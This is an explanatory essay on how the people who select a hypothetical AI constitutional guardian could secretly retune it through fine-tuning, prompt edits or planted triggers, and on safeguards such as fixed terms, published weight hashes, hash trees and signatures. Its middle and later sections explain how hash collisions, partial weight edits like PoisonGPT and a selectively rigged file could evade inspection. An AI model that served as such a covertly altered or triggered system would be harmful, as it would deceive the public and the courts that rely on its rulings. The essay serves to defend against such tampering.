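# Committing Not to Retune an AI Constitutional Guardian After Deployment

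## What is an AI constitutional guardian, and why might its selectors retune it?

An AI constitutional guardian is a proposed AI system with authority to rule on whether public officials have kept to a constitution. It would do work that constitutional and supreme courts do now, such as deciding whether a president may stand for another term. No state has one. Its selectors are the people or bodies that choose it and might be able to alter it. They could be a parliament, a ministry, an appointments commission, or a company that runs the system for the state. Retuning is any change made after deployment to the model, its instructions or the surrounding software that alters how the guardian rules.

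A government that dislikes a court's rulings can attack the judges in public, add new ones or, where tenure rules are weak, remove them, but it cannot directly change how a sitting judge thinks. It can do this to an AI guardian by retuning it, and the retuned guardian would go on hearing cases under the same name. Four kinds of commitment might prevent this: freezing the model and publishing a fingerprint of it, fixing its instructions, requiring several independent parties to approve any update, and keeping a public register of versions. They are needed partly because of how language models work and partly because of an incentive problem that long predates computers.

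### What there is to alter

A guardian built with present technology would use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model's weights, a very long list of numbers, determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. In training, the developer sets the weights by feeding the model an immense amount of text and adjusting them step by step until the model predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. The model would write a ruling by making many such predictions in a row, based on the constitution, the filings and whatever else the operator has given it.

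Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. A ministry that wanted a guardian more lenient towards presidents could train the model on sample judgments in which presidents win. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every case the model reads, and it leaves the weights unchanged. In a toy example from Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026), a model with the system prompt "Respond in all caps" answers in capitals even if the user never asked for them. The model also works with other software, such as the search tool that fetches precedents for it. In her speech *Without Fear or Favour* (2026), Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, included retrieval tools and safety filters among the things that shape a model's output.

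Retuning a guardian need not take long. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model, so it can use a small fraction of the computing that the original training required, and editing a system prompt takes minutes. Neither requires a judicial vacancy or a parliamentary vote. Posner and Saran caution that fine-tuning is "not an easy or straightforward process", since someone has to settle the training data, the base model, the role of experts and the standard for judging the results. But they were discussing how to make a model decide more like human judges. A selector who wants a particular answer in one class of case has a narrower goal, and can tell immediately whether the new version gives that answer.

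Outsiders would struggle to detect retuning, because the parties to a case only send text in and get text back, while the model runs on the operator's machines. One odd ruling proves little, because operators commonly run language models with some randomness, so the same filings can produce different answers on different days. Constitutional disputes also have no established correct answer to check a ruling against. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), which tests language models with experiments first run on human judges, prefers experiments to real cases partly because an experiment's design settles the legally correct outcome in advance, while in a real case that outcome is often unclear. A selector accused of retuning could always reply that the guardian read the law that way.

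### Courts and models in late 2026

Courts so far use AI as an aid. South African judges increasingly use it while the judiciary's policy on it is still a draft, according to Mawson's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (2026). India is piloting a legal research assistant for judges, according to *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026). Abu Dhabi's plans go furthest, with a platform that will prepare rulings under human supervision from 2027, according to Titarenko's *Феміда на алгоритмах* ("Themis on algorithms"). People still conduct constitutional review. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Constitutional Adjudication* compared jurisdictions including the European Union, Estonia, the United States and four Arab states. It found that AI had only an assistive role and argued that this should not change.

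*Judge AI* is the most direct experiment on whether a model could do the judging. It repeats a test that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn published in 2016, in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the defendant was a Croat who regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation or a Serb who mocked the tribunal, and whether the precedent in the file supported upholding or reversing the conviction. The precedent was legally relevant to the appeal, but the defendant's later conduct was not.

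Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, and ran it 25 times in each of the four conditions. Precedent had a statistically significant effect on the model's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. The human judges did roughly the opposite. The contrast was sharpest when a sympathetic defendant faced a precedent for conviction. The model upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges did so about 40 per cent of the time. In this respect GPT-4o resembled the law students who had taken the same test.

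Posner and Saran decline to conclude that the model was the better judge, since that would make students better judges than professionals. They see a place for AI judges only where officials can apply rules mechanically and the public agrees that they should. Their evidence covers only one case and a small group of judges, and GPT-4o read summaries of the longest documents because the full texts exceeded its limits. When they tried newer models, 12 of 14 further runs were again closer to the students, but some of those models did respond to the defendant's character, though not all in the same direction. Only some models, then, are indifferent to who the parties are, and selectors can look for that trait or avoid it.

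It is less settled how easily a change of instructions changes a ruling. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2024) asked ChatGPT and Claude to decide two US Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on affirmative action. When no method was specified, both systems followed existing precedent and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. When told to apply originalism, which follows the constitution's original meaning, both overruled those precedents. Both changed their answers again when given standard counterarguments. Coan and Surden conclude that AI doesn't change the amount of human judgment in constitutional law but shifts it to whoever picks the model and frames the question.

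*Judge AI* offers contrary evidence. Posner and Saran tried several rewordings to make GPT-4o decide more like the human judges, and most failed. When they told it to reason as a legal realist, who lets policy and morality bear on the outcome, it gave realist-sounding reasons for the same formalist result. Telling it to weigh sympathy did not make sympathy affect its decisions, though it did make the model ignore precedent. The defendant's character began to affect its answers only when they asked it to assess the lower court as a scholar instead of ruling as a judge.

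The two results are compatible. Coan and Surden named a well-known school of interpretation, whose answers in those disputes the models could have learned from their training texts, whereas Posner and Saran wanted something judges do but never write down. A prompt is therefore an unreliable way to steer a model. But selectors could try any number of wordings on a private copy of the guardian, with the pending case as the test, and install the one that works, which they could not do with a human judge.

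Sharp was writing about today's judicial aids when she warned of "system capture", but her worry applies with more force to a guardian. She argued that if courts come to depend on a few proprietary systems "updated invisibly and controlled externally", judicial reasoning may become less independent in practice even though the courts remain formally independent. She expected gradual drift rather than a coup, and noted that a model bought by the executive may reflect the executive's priorities without anyone behaving improperly. A vendor's routine upgrade can also change rulings, and unannounced edits to system prompts have already changed the answers of public chatbots.

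### A president near the limit

Suppose a republic's constitution limits presidents to two terms. After a disputed succession, its parliament installs a guardian to rule on presidential term limits. The guardian hears about 40 cases a year, on whether a few months as acting president count as a term, whether a former president may return, or whether a proposed amendment is valid. A state agency runs it with a private vendor. Some years later, a popular president nears the end of a second term and wants to stand again. The guardian, as installed, would not allow this, but the president's appointees now head the agency that runs it.

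The president's wish is a common one. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg et al., 2020) traced 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000 onwards and found that about a third of those who reached the end of their prescribed term tried to stay. None of them ignored the constitution outright. Most sought to amend it, and others asked a court to interpret the limit away, a strategy that failed only once. Only Colombia's court halted an attempt; Niger's tried and failed. The courts' failures had little to do with difficulty in reading the text. A term limit is about as clear as constitutional rules get, so the case for a machine that applies rules mechanically looks unusually good here.

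El Salvador offers a human example of this manoeuvre. In September 2021, its top court allowed President Nayib Bukele to seek a second consecutive term despite a constitutional ban. The judges who made the ruling had taken their seats only that May (Taipei Times, 2021). They held that running again was his human right (Reuters, *El Salvador scraps presidential term limits, opening door for another Bukele term*, 2025). Kazakhstan had a less dramatic case in 2026, when its Constitutional Court ruled that a new constitution resets the count of presidential terms (The Insider, *Kazakhstan's Constitutional Court allows Tokayev to "reset" presidential term*).

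Bukele's allies had to replace judges in full view of the press, but the hypothetical president could just add a sentence to the guardian's system prompt instructing it to interpret term limits in light of voters' right to choose. The guardian's other 39 or so rulings that year might not change.

### The commitment problem

Those who install a guardian usually don't plan to retune it. When parliament sets it up, no party knows whom its rulings will hurt, and every party gains if the country believes the guardian is independent. Losers then accept its verdicts, and a party voted out of office is willing to give up power because it trusts the rules for winning it back. Once a ruling threatens those in office, however, they have an interest in retuning the guardian. Social scientists call this a commitment problem. An actor benefits from making a promise and later benefits from breaking it,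 and others foresee this and discount the promise from the start.

Let G be the value of a favourable ruling to the president, C the effort and expense of retuning, p the chance that outsiders discover it, and L the president's loss if they do. The president gains by retuning whenever G is greater than C + pL. Replacing a bench of judges is laborious and public, so C is high and p is close to 1. For an unprotected guardian, C is close to 0 and p may be too. The ruling here is worth a presidency, so if outsiders would catch one secret change in twenty, L would have to exceed twenty times the value of a presidency to deter retuning.

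Political economists have studied the same structure in public finance. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, retells Douglass North and Barry Weingast's account of the English Crown's borrowing. Before 1688, the Crown often broke the terms of its loans, and lenders charged it more for the risk. Credit improved after major changes in taxes and loan terms came to require the assent of Parliament, which could credibly threaten to remove the monarch. Keeping the bargain then served the interests of those who had made it. The essay contrasts this with the document that the AI company Anthropic calls a constitution for its model Claude. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document, and could rewrite it or retrain the model at any time. The essay objects that "the constitution contains its own override." A republic with sole control of its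 guardian's weights and prompt is in the same position as Anthropic.

### From one court to a whole regime

Some writers expect AI to solve commitment problems. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It argues that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values without loss and to build institutions that pursue those values for millions of years. Rivals who distrust each other could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give those systems the power to enforce it. The paper treats storing values as nearly certain to work and preventing drift in the AI's goals as less certain, and it acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to align such a system reliably.

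MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, uses the argument to describe how a dominant power could fix a constitution indefinitely. The power would align an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then either give the AGI control of the state or build every military and police AI to obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes. It would store copies of the AGI's weights in several locations so that no accident could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, it would bring the original AGI back from storage to check that they still held to their original goals, as if Americans could summon Madison and Hamilton to ask what they had meant. MacAskill thinks single countries could do the same, and that pairs of countries could bind themselves by AI-enforced treaties if each could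 verify what the other's systems would do.

On this scale, a retuned guardian would do far more harm than one bad ruling, because the police and the army would follow its reading of the constitution. The recipe also starts with a power that wants the constitution to last. The president in the example does not want this, though the people who passed on the guardian did. Stored copies protect a constitution against fire, error and the AI's own drift. They help against a government that wants to load a different version only if someone outside its control holds a copy and can prove it is genuine.

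## What does tenure do for a judge, and does an AI need an equivalent?

Under the Stuart kings, English judges usually held office at the king's pleasure, so he could dismiss them if he disliked their view of the law. In 1686 James II wanted the courts to confirm that he could exempt Catholic officers from a statute barring them from public posts. He asked the judges for their views, dismissed several who disagreed, and won the test case, *Godden v Hales*, before a bench that included their replacements. The Act of Settlement of 1701 ended the Crown's power to dismiss judges at will. Judges would hold office during good behaviour, and only an address (a formal request) from both Houses of Parliament could remove them. Sharp notes that the rule still protects senior judges, and that Parliament passed it in the public interest rather than as a favour to the judges.

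Article III of the US Constitution likewise lets federal judges keep their posts during good behaviour and forbids any cut in their pay while they serve. Alexander Hamilton defended both rules in *The Federalist*, a series of essays urging ratification. In No. 78 he argued that courts need permanent office to withstand the other branches, because they control neither the army nor the budget and have only their judgment. He thought judges on temporary appointments would defer to whoever could reappoint them. In No. 79 he defended the pay rule on the principle that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will."

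According to Popotas (2026), in *AI and Judicial Independence*, the international standard is the UN's Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary of 6 September 1985. They call for guaranteed tenure until a retirement age or the end of a fixed term, and for legal protection of judges' pay and pensions. They allow removal only when incapacity or misconduct makes a judge unfit to serve.

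Many constitutional courts give their judges one long term instead of a job for life. *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts* (Ginsburg, 2002) reports non-renewable terms of 12 years in Germany and nine in France. Of the 18 post-communist courts Ginsburg compared, 15 had fixed terms of between six and 11 years. He points out that a "life" appointment can be shorter than a fixed term, because most such systems set a retirement age and a government can appoint a loyal lawyer late in a career. The ban on a second term matters as much as the length of the first, since a judge who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides it. Letting a government extend a judge's term at its discretion creates the same problem. Popotas cites a ruling against Poland by the Court of Justice of the European Union, which found that such a power over judges past retirement age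 left them open to influence.

### Motives and replacements

A judge may have reasons to rule against the government, such as the text of the law, conscience and professional standing. The judge may also have incentives to rule for it, if the government controls their promotion, salary or job. A judge gives way when the incentives outweigh the reasons. Tenure reduces these incentives towards zero. It doesn't make a judge wiser or braver, and some incentives remain, because a judge who will need work after leaving the bench may think about future employers.

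James II could frighten judges into changing their minds, but he could also dismiss them and appoint others whose v was already small. Tenure prevents this replacement too, because the judge who would have ruled against the king is still on the bench when the case arrives. For human judges, one legal rule guards against both pressure and replacement, so there is seldom any need to distinguish them, but the distinction matters a great deal for an AI.

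### Why rulers grant tenure

A ruler who grants judges tenure gives up a useful power over them. In 1975 William Landes and Richard Posner (not the Posner of *Judge AI*) offered an economic explanation for why a ruler would do this. They treated a statute as a bargain in which an interest group supports legislators in return for a law. The group will offer more support for a law that lasts. Independent judges make laws last longer because they enforce the original bargain even when current legislators would prefer another reading.

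Independent courts can make a law much more valuable to the group it benefits. Suppose a law is worth b a year to a group, the interest rate is r, and in each later year there is a chance q that compliant judges will end the benefit by reinterpreting the law. The law's present value is b/(r + q). If b is 1 and r is 5 per cent, a law that is certain to last is worth 20. If q is 15 per cent, it is worth 5. Legislators who can promise independent courts can therefore charge four times as much for the same law.

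Ginsburg doubts that this explains independent courts, because a later legislature can repeal the law and also controls the judges' budget. Boudreaux and Pritchard (1994), in *Reassessing the role of the independent judiciary in enforcing interest-group bargains*, object that the theory leaves out collective-action problems. All legislators may gain from independent courts, but each would rather leave the burden of protecting them to the others.

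Ginsburg prefers an insurance theory, which builds on Mark Ramseyer's argument that politicians keep courts independent when they expect elections to continue and expect to lose them. If they expected to stay in power, they would want courts they could manipulate. Ginsburg applies this to drafting constitutions. A party will accept judicial review when P × H is greater than A, where P is the chance that it loses power, H is the harm an unchecked government could then do to it, and A is the burden of having judges who may rule against it while it governs.

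The two theories make opposite predictions about a country with one dominant party. If courts exist to make promises credible, the dominant party's weaker partners should demand strong courts. If courts are insurance, the dominant party should want weak courts, because it expects to govern. Ginsburg finds more support for the insurance theory. Charles de Gaulle, confident of winning elections, gave France a constitutional council that only a few office-holders could petition. President Giscard d'Estaing, whose own party was small, let parliamentary minorities petition it in 1974. In Bulgaria, where the communist party stayed intact and wrote the new constitution quickly, the public got no access to the court. In Hungary, where power was dispersed, access was very wide.

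His statistical comparison of the 18 post-communist courts also links independent and powerful courts to divided politics. The sample is small, though, and some cases fit the theory poorly. Romania's leading party was 59 percentage points ahead of its nearest rival and its judges had six-year terms, as the theory would suggest, but Armenia's judges had life tenure even though its leading party was 58 points ahead.

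The theory may hold even for dictators. In *The "Case" for Independent Courts*, Davis (2024) studied autocracies from 1960 to 2010. She estimated each ruler's risk of losing power from the ruler's age, civil unrest and economic crisis, then compared it with judicial independence, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Rulers at higher risk tended to have more independent courts, which Davis attributes to their fear of punishment after leaving office. The effect was statistically significant but small, with each additional unit of estimated risk associated with a 0.015 increase in judicial independence.

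*Judges and Politicians*, a chapter on the origins of judicial independence, argues instead that political competition reduces this independence in regimes that are neither settled democracies nor settled autocracies, because a weak incumbent needs obedient courts more than a strong one does. The two accounts may describe different moments, since a politician who fears defeat has reason to want both neutral courts in the long run and a favourable ruling before the next election.

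### When selectors would bind themselves

Ginsburg's inequality roughly indicates when selectors would give up the power to retune an AI guardian. When the imagined republic's parliament installs its guardian, every party can picture itself in opposition, so P is high for all of them. H may be higher than it would be with a human court, because retuning is so easy that the next government could turn the guardian against its opponents within days. A party that keeps the power to retune also passes it on to its successors, so the guardian works as insurance only if no government can retune it, including one led by the party that created it.

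Testing could make the bargain easier or harder to reach. The parties can question a candidate guardian for months before installing it, so they can learn much more about it than confirmation hearings reveal about a human judge. But if they test it on the most likely disputes, they may also learn which party would lose, and that party may refuse to sign.

A few years later the popular president has a low P and much to gain from a favourable ruling. A weak president would have a higher P but, if *Judges and Politicians* is right, might want an obedient guardian even more. Neither can be relied on to renew the promise, so it has to be in force already and hard to undo. In Ginsburg's explanation, later politicians don't abolish independent courts because constitutions are hard to amend and a government that manipulates a court suffers politically. A rule against retuning that appears only in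 the operating agency's manual has no such protection, since the president's appointees can rewrite the manual.

### Volokh's case for short terms

The fullest argument that an AI judge needs no tenure comes from *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019), a thought experiment in which software learns to write judicial opinions as persuasive as those of good human judges. Volokh proposes a contest in which an AI and several human judges write opinions in the same cases, and a panel compares them without knowing who wrote which. If the AI did at least as well as the average human candidate, he would in principle accept it as a judge, provided that its operators could protect it adequately against hacking. He allows that people might still want a human council to decide the most contested constitutional questions.

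According to Volokh, judges have life tenure because threats to their jobs or salaries can change their rulings. An AI has no job it wants to keep and no next post to seek, so he sees "little reason to want life tenure for AI judges." Improving technology is also a reason to avoid it. People replace their computers about every three years, and Volokh suggests replacing AI judges at the same rate, with a new contest each time among the systems then available.

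Volokh anticipates the objection that the US Supreme Court's philosophy might then change abruptly every three years, when a court is supposed to resist temporary passions such as an overreaction to terrorism or street crime. He suggests that the panel choosing the judges could provide the stability. Its members could serve staggered 18-year terms and run the contest every three years, so that the software would keep up with the technology while the people choosing it changed slowly. He borrowed the 18-year figure from proposals to limit Supreme Court justices' terms, and says another length would work too.

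Volokh also considers whether an AI might come to want to keep its job. His solution is to bar reappointment, a rule that many constitutional courts apply to human judges. The old worry about future employers could return if AI systems became so sophisticated that people thought they had a right to compete for other interesting jobs. He regards this possibility as even more hypothetical than the rest of the essay.

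### What the argument leaves open

Volokh argues that, in the terms used above, w is zero for an AI, because promotions and pay cuts won't sway a guardian that doesn't care about them. The argument is strong for the guardian itself, but the people around it still have careers. A company that supplies the guardian will want to supply the next one too, and can train it to please the evaluators. A ban on reappointing the same software would not stop its maker from winning the next contest. Popotas, writing about AI as an aid to human judges, argues that technicians who run such systems in court need as much protection from pressure as judges do. The evaluators need that protection too, and Volokh's scheme gives the panel tenure through 18-year terms.

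The larger gap concerns v, the reasons for ruling against the government, which retuning can change directly. Retuning requires no reward and works even if the guardian cannot feel fear. The guardian's lack of personal interests makes tenure seem unnecessary, but it also leaves a retuned guardian with no reason to resign or complain.

Volokh discusses alteration separately, in the part of the essay on hacking. He imagines outsiders breaking in to modify the code, a rogue designer selling access through a backdoor, and designers following orders from a company that has its own cases before the courts. He also imagines a court secretly reprogrammed to favour one side when certain cues appear. He sees bribes and threats as the human counterpart, so the choice between human and AI judges is partly a choice between kinds of hacking, since AI judges are probably immune to bribes and human judges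 have no code to modify.

Volokh thinks the danger could be greater with AI, because one program may decide a large share of a country's cases, so an attacker could gain far more by compromising it than by corrupting a single judge. A guardian that hears every case on presidential term limits is an extreme example. Volokh suggests that inspectors could audit the code, much as regulators check slot machines, and that courts could publish the software for anyone to test. He also hopes that armies and security agencies, which will face the same problem, will find solutions that courts can copy.

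Some of those suggestions would protect better than others against the people who select the judge. Volokh's list of hackers leaves out the government that chooses the judge, although he mentions elsewhere that a president might appoint a justice to secure a particular vote. Military-grade security keeps out people without authorisation, but in the imagined republic the president's appointees run the agency and hold the passwords, so better security would only strengthen their control. Publishing the software is more promising because it gives outsiders something to compare.

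Another difficulty is that Volokh's plan for testing AI judges allows retuning. He proposes giving them pairs of cases that differ only in, say, a witness's race. If the results differ and the explanation fails to convince the evaluators, someone can tweak the program. The purpose is sensible, but a system that permits well-meant corrections at any time needs rules about who may make them and how the public will find out, because otherwise a selector can describe any change as a correction.

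### Replacement on a schedule

Volokh's short terms are compatible with a ban on retuning. A constitutional court judge with a nine-year term has a short term by American standards, but the government cannot dismiss the judge over a ruling during that time. A guardian could similarly have a three-year term during which nobody could retune it, and the panel would choose a successor in public at the end.

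At about 40 cases a year, the republic's guardian would decide roughly 120 before being replaced. Suppose the dispute over a third presidential term arrives in month 20. If the agency could retune the guardian, the president's appointees could change it that month, while the case was pending, without announcing it. Under Volokh's schedule combined with a ban on retuning, they would have to wait another 16 months for the next contest and then persuade a panel that other governments had partly chosen. The whole country would also know that a new guardian was taking over.

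The composition of the panel then matters a great deal. If it has nine members on staggered 18-year terms, one seat falls vacant every two years. A president who made every appointment would fill four seats over two four-year terms, one short of a majority, but five over two five-year terms. Ginsburg observes that a court loses its value as insurance when one person appoints every judge. He describes how Germany, by requiring a two-thirds majority, led its main parties to share out the seats on its constitutional court. A similar rule for the panel would make its independence depend less on the electoral calendar.

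Scheduled replacement can still be abused. Volokh would let evaluators include ideologically important questions in the contest. The usual objection to asking human nominees about future cases is that they would later feel bound by their answers. He thinks this doesn't apply to software, though he adds that the systems could be programmed to refuse such questions. But if a panel asked three candidates the term-limit question and installed the one whose answer favoured the president, it would in effect have decided the case. One safeguard would be to let the outgoing guardian finish every case filed before the handover. The president could then gain from the change only by filing after it, and everyone who had watched the contest would see that.

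### The adjudicator that never changes

Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, worry about the opposite danger, that AI adjudicators will change too little. Human judges age, learn new facts and have experiences outside the law that no lawmaker planned. They also retire and die, and a new generation gradually replaces them. The law absorbs social change in these ways without anyone directing it. Their example is the US Supreme Court, which seemed to shift its views after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and again after the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib became public. They doubt that an AI would adapt in that way by itself, or that the public would accept the change as legitimate if it did.

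Volokh replies that if a society wants its law to follow changing values, it can hold the contest often and choose evaluators who share those values. He adds that human courts can change too slowly because influential judges tend to keep the outlook they acquired decades earlier. An AI chosen by people in touch with current opinion might reflect that opinion better.

Volokh's scheme could let the law keep changing, but it gives a panel the power to decide which changes in public opinion the next guardian should reflect. No president decides what a sitting judge will learn from a war or a scandal, whereas a panel under political control could present a favour to the president as an update in values. Re and Solow-Niederman raise a version of this problem when they ask whether governments and programmers could agree on how to carry out such updates, and who would control them. They also observe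 that fast cycles of revision suit a changing technology, while the rule of law favours fewer and smaller changes.

How much change a guardian needs depends on its work. A court that interprets broad phrases such as "cruel punishment" may have to reconsider them as attitudes shift. A rule that a president may serve two terms needs much less reinterpretation, and voters who no longer want it can amend the constitution. Preventing the republic's guardian from reinterpreting its rule for three years would therefore do little harm, although freezing the system also preserves any errors it started with. It is harder to prove that the guardian deciding the case in month 20 is the one the panel installed, because an AI can be changed without any visible sign, whereas everyone in Westminster Hall could see when James II had replaced his judges.

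## What does freezing and hashing the weights guarantee?

A panel can freeze its guardian's weights and publish a hash of them so that people can recognise the guardian later. Freezing means nobody trains the model after a set date, so it starts every case with the same weights. Digital error correction, which repairs damaged bits, can preserve those weights almost indefinitely, as Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* notes.

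Freezing the weights is only a promise, but a hash lets others check that it was kept. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the current standard, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one.

In the imagined republic, the panel would compute the hash of the weights file before the first case and print it in the official gazette and several newspapers, so that nobody could quietly withdraw it. In month 20, an inspector could hash the file the agency holds and compare the result with the printed hash. If they match, the agency has the file the panel froze. If they differ, the file has changed, but the hashes don't show what changed.

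Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, used this procedure on a small scale. Siddiqui had published a data file on retired AI models along with its hash, and Ku recomputed the hash and found that it matched. They add that the match proves only that the bytes are identical and doesn't make the data more complete.

### Two files with one hash

There are far more possible files than possible hashes, so some files must share a hash. A hash function is secure if nobody can find such files in practice. It has preimage resistance if nobody given only a hash can find a file that produces it. It has second-preimage resistance if nobody given one file can find a different file with the same hash. Collision resistance is a stronger requirement because it means nobody can find any two different files with the same hash, even when free to choose both.

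An outsider who wants to substitute a false guardian undetected has to match a hash that the panel has already published. The selectors may have an easier task, because they can prepare files before anyone publishes a hash. They could build one model that enforces the term limit and another that favours their president, then adjust both until the hashes match. They would submit the first for testing and swap in the second when they needed it, and the inspector's hash check would not detect the change. Collision resistance is therefore the most important property of the hash function when the party making the commitment is the one most likely to cheat.

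Collision resistance is also the easiest of these protections to break. With a hash of n bits, matching a given hash takes about 2^n attempts, because each attempt has one chance in 2^n of succeeding. Finding a collision takes only about 2^(n/2) attempts, because k files form about k²/2 pairs and any pair may match. The same effect makes a shared birthday likely in a group of 23 people. For SHA-256, the figures are 2^256 and 2^128. Even 2^128 is about 3.4 × 10^38, so a billion machines each computing a trillion hashes a second would need roughly 11 billion years, and nobody has published a practical shortcut.

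MD5, an older hash function that some software still uses, is unsuitable here. Its 128-bit hashes would allow collisions after 2^64 attempts even if its design were sound. But the design is flawed. Researchers published the first collision in 2004, and a laptop can now produce one in seconds. In one version of the attack, the attacker takes any two files and adds a short block of junk to each to make their hashes agree. A large weights file has room for such a block. Matching an MD5 hash that someone else has already published is still impractical, so MD5 might stop an outsider but not the selectors.

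A lottery fraud shows what an insider can do with a weak check. Eddie Tipton was security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association and wrote the software that picked winning numbers for several American states. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), an accomplice told investigators that Tipton had inserted his own version of a file, with the same size and checksum as the genuine one, while an outside auditor watched online. A checksum is a short value computed from a file, and many kinds guard only against accidental errors.

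The altered file left most draws random, and Tipton could predict the numbers only when a draw fell on one of three dates in the year, on a Wednesday or Saturday, after 8 pm. Four Wisconsin draws between 2007 and 2010 met those conditions. Analysts later recreated the conditions on the original machines and got the same winning numbers. They also found that the file was not the one the association had submitted for outside verification. The Gazette (2017) reported that Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a sentence of up to 25 years.

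The checksum story depends on the accomplice's account. But a file that misbehaves on three dates a year is close to what the president's appointees would want, a guardian that decides 39 cases normally and favours them in the fortieth.

### Checking two terabytes

A guardian with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. Hashing it all at a gigabyte a second would take a little over half an hour, which is acceptable for a full inspection. An inspector who wants to check only one part of the file can use a hash tree to do so without obtaining the rest.

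The panel cuts the file into about 2,000 one-gigabyte pieces and hashes each piece. These hashes are the leaves of the tree. The panel then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 1,000 hashes, then 500, and so on. After 11 rounds, one hash remains, called the root, which the panel publishes.

To prove that a piece belongs to the file, the agency hands over the piece and one neighbouring hash from each round. The inspector hashes the piece, joins the result to its neighbour, hashes the pair, and repeats this up to the top. If the final result equals the published root, the piece is genuine. The proof is 11 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 352 bytes, and the inspector doesn't need to see the other 1,999 pieces.

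But each proof covers only one piece. If the selectors had altered a single piece, an inspector who sampled 20 at random would have a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Fine-tuning often changes weights throughout a model, but it can also change only some of them. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers edited a small part of a public model's weights to make it answer a factual question falsely, and its other answers were largely unaffected. An inspector looking for a change to one constitutional rule should therefore hash every piece.

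### Who approved the file?

A digital signature shows who approved a particular file. The signer keeps one number secret, the private key, and publishes a related one, the public key. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed that hash, and nobody without the private key can feasibly forge the signature.

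AI companies have begun to sign their models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released the first full version of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). A specification followed in June. The signer lists the hash of every file in the model and signs the whole list, so a recipient can detect a change to any file (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025).

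NVIDIA has signed every model in its public catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). For very large models, the coalition recommends hashing parts of files separately and computing a root hash for the whole. Google (2023) argued that signatures would expose attacks like PoisonGPT, because a tampered model would either fail the signature check or be traceable to whoever signed it.

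These tools mainly protect a user against someone who tampers with a model after its developer has signed it. In the republic, the signer may be the one who cheats. If the agency holds the key, it can produce a valid signature for a retuned guardian as easily as for the original. The published hash would expose the substitution, because it identifies one file for the whole term and any other file fails the comparison, no matter who signed it. Signatures still help at the start, because if the governing party, the opposition and the vendor all sign the original hash, none of them can later claim to have approved a different file.

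A signature is also no evidence of quality. The Coalition for Secure AI says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. The signer can attach test results to the signed record, but readers then have to trust whoever ran the tests. A guardian can have a valid signature even if it misreads the constitution or the selectors planted a flaw in it before the freeze.

### What voting-machine checks have caught and missed

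American election officials have used hashes for years to check that voting machines contain approved software. Zero Day's *Voting's Hash Problem* traces the demand for such checks to 2003, when the manufacturer Diebold installed uncertified software on machines in four California counties. Today a federally accredited laboratory tests each system and produces a trusted hash of the certified software. Local officials then hash the software on their own machines and compare the result with the trusted hash.

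In 2020 Brian Mechler, an engineer examining voting machines for Texas, forgot to load the trusted hash before running a check. The tool, which came from the manufacturer ES&S, still reported a match, even though it had nothing to compare. Mechler found the same fault with every ES&S model he tested. Apparently, the federal laboratories had confirmed that manufacturers supplied a checking tool but had not tested whether it worked.

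Appel and Greenhalgh report in *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing* that ES&S told its technicians to create reference hashes from the first installation and compare later hashes with those. A machine that began with the wrong software would therefore pass every later check. To avoid this, the republic's inspector should take the reference hash from the panel's original publication, never from the agency.

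The checks did find discrepancies. WhoWhatWhy, a news site, attributes a mismatch in the Texas examinations to an uncertified installation method. ES&S told counties to ignore mismatches on its ExpressVote machines, saying they came from a small image file that displayed a copyright date. State officials replied that the counties had only the company's word for this. Mechler warned that an insider would now know which file to corrupt.

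Zero Day reports that, with the presidential election weeks away, the laboratories, the federal Election Assistance Commission and the state still agreed that counties could use the software. They may well have been right about the image file. But the episode shows that detecting a mismatch achieves little without a rule for what must happen next, since a hash can reveal a change but cannot prevent one. A law could bar the guardian from hearing cases until the hashes match again, and forbid anyone from waiving a mismatch as harmless.

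Texas has since tightened its procedures. In *Hash Validation Procedures for Logic and Accuracy Testing*, Ingram (2022) told officials that state law now requires a check before every election, and told them not to use a manufacturer's tool to compare the hashes. The Texas Secretary of State's training slides, *Mastering Hash Validation* (2026), give the minimum sample as ten devices of each type or 5 per cent, whichever is fewer. A county with 60 devices of one type must therefore check three. If someone had altered one of the 60, a random sample of three would have a 5 per cent chance of including it.

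The slides also give the length of a SHA-256 hash as 32 characters. The correct number is 64, as in the slides' own example. Officials who find a mismatch should first confirm that they have the right reference file and followed the right steps, then call the state or the vendor, although the vendor is one of the parties being checked.

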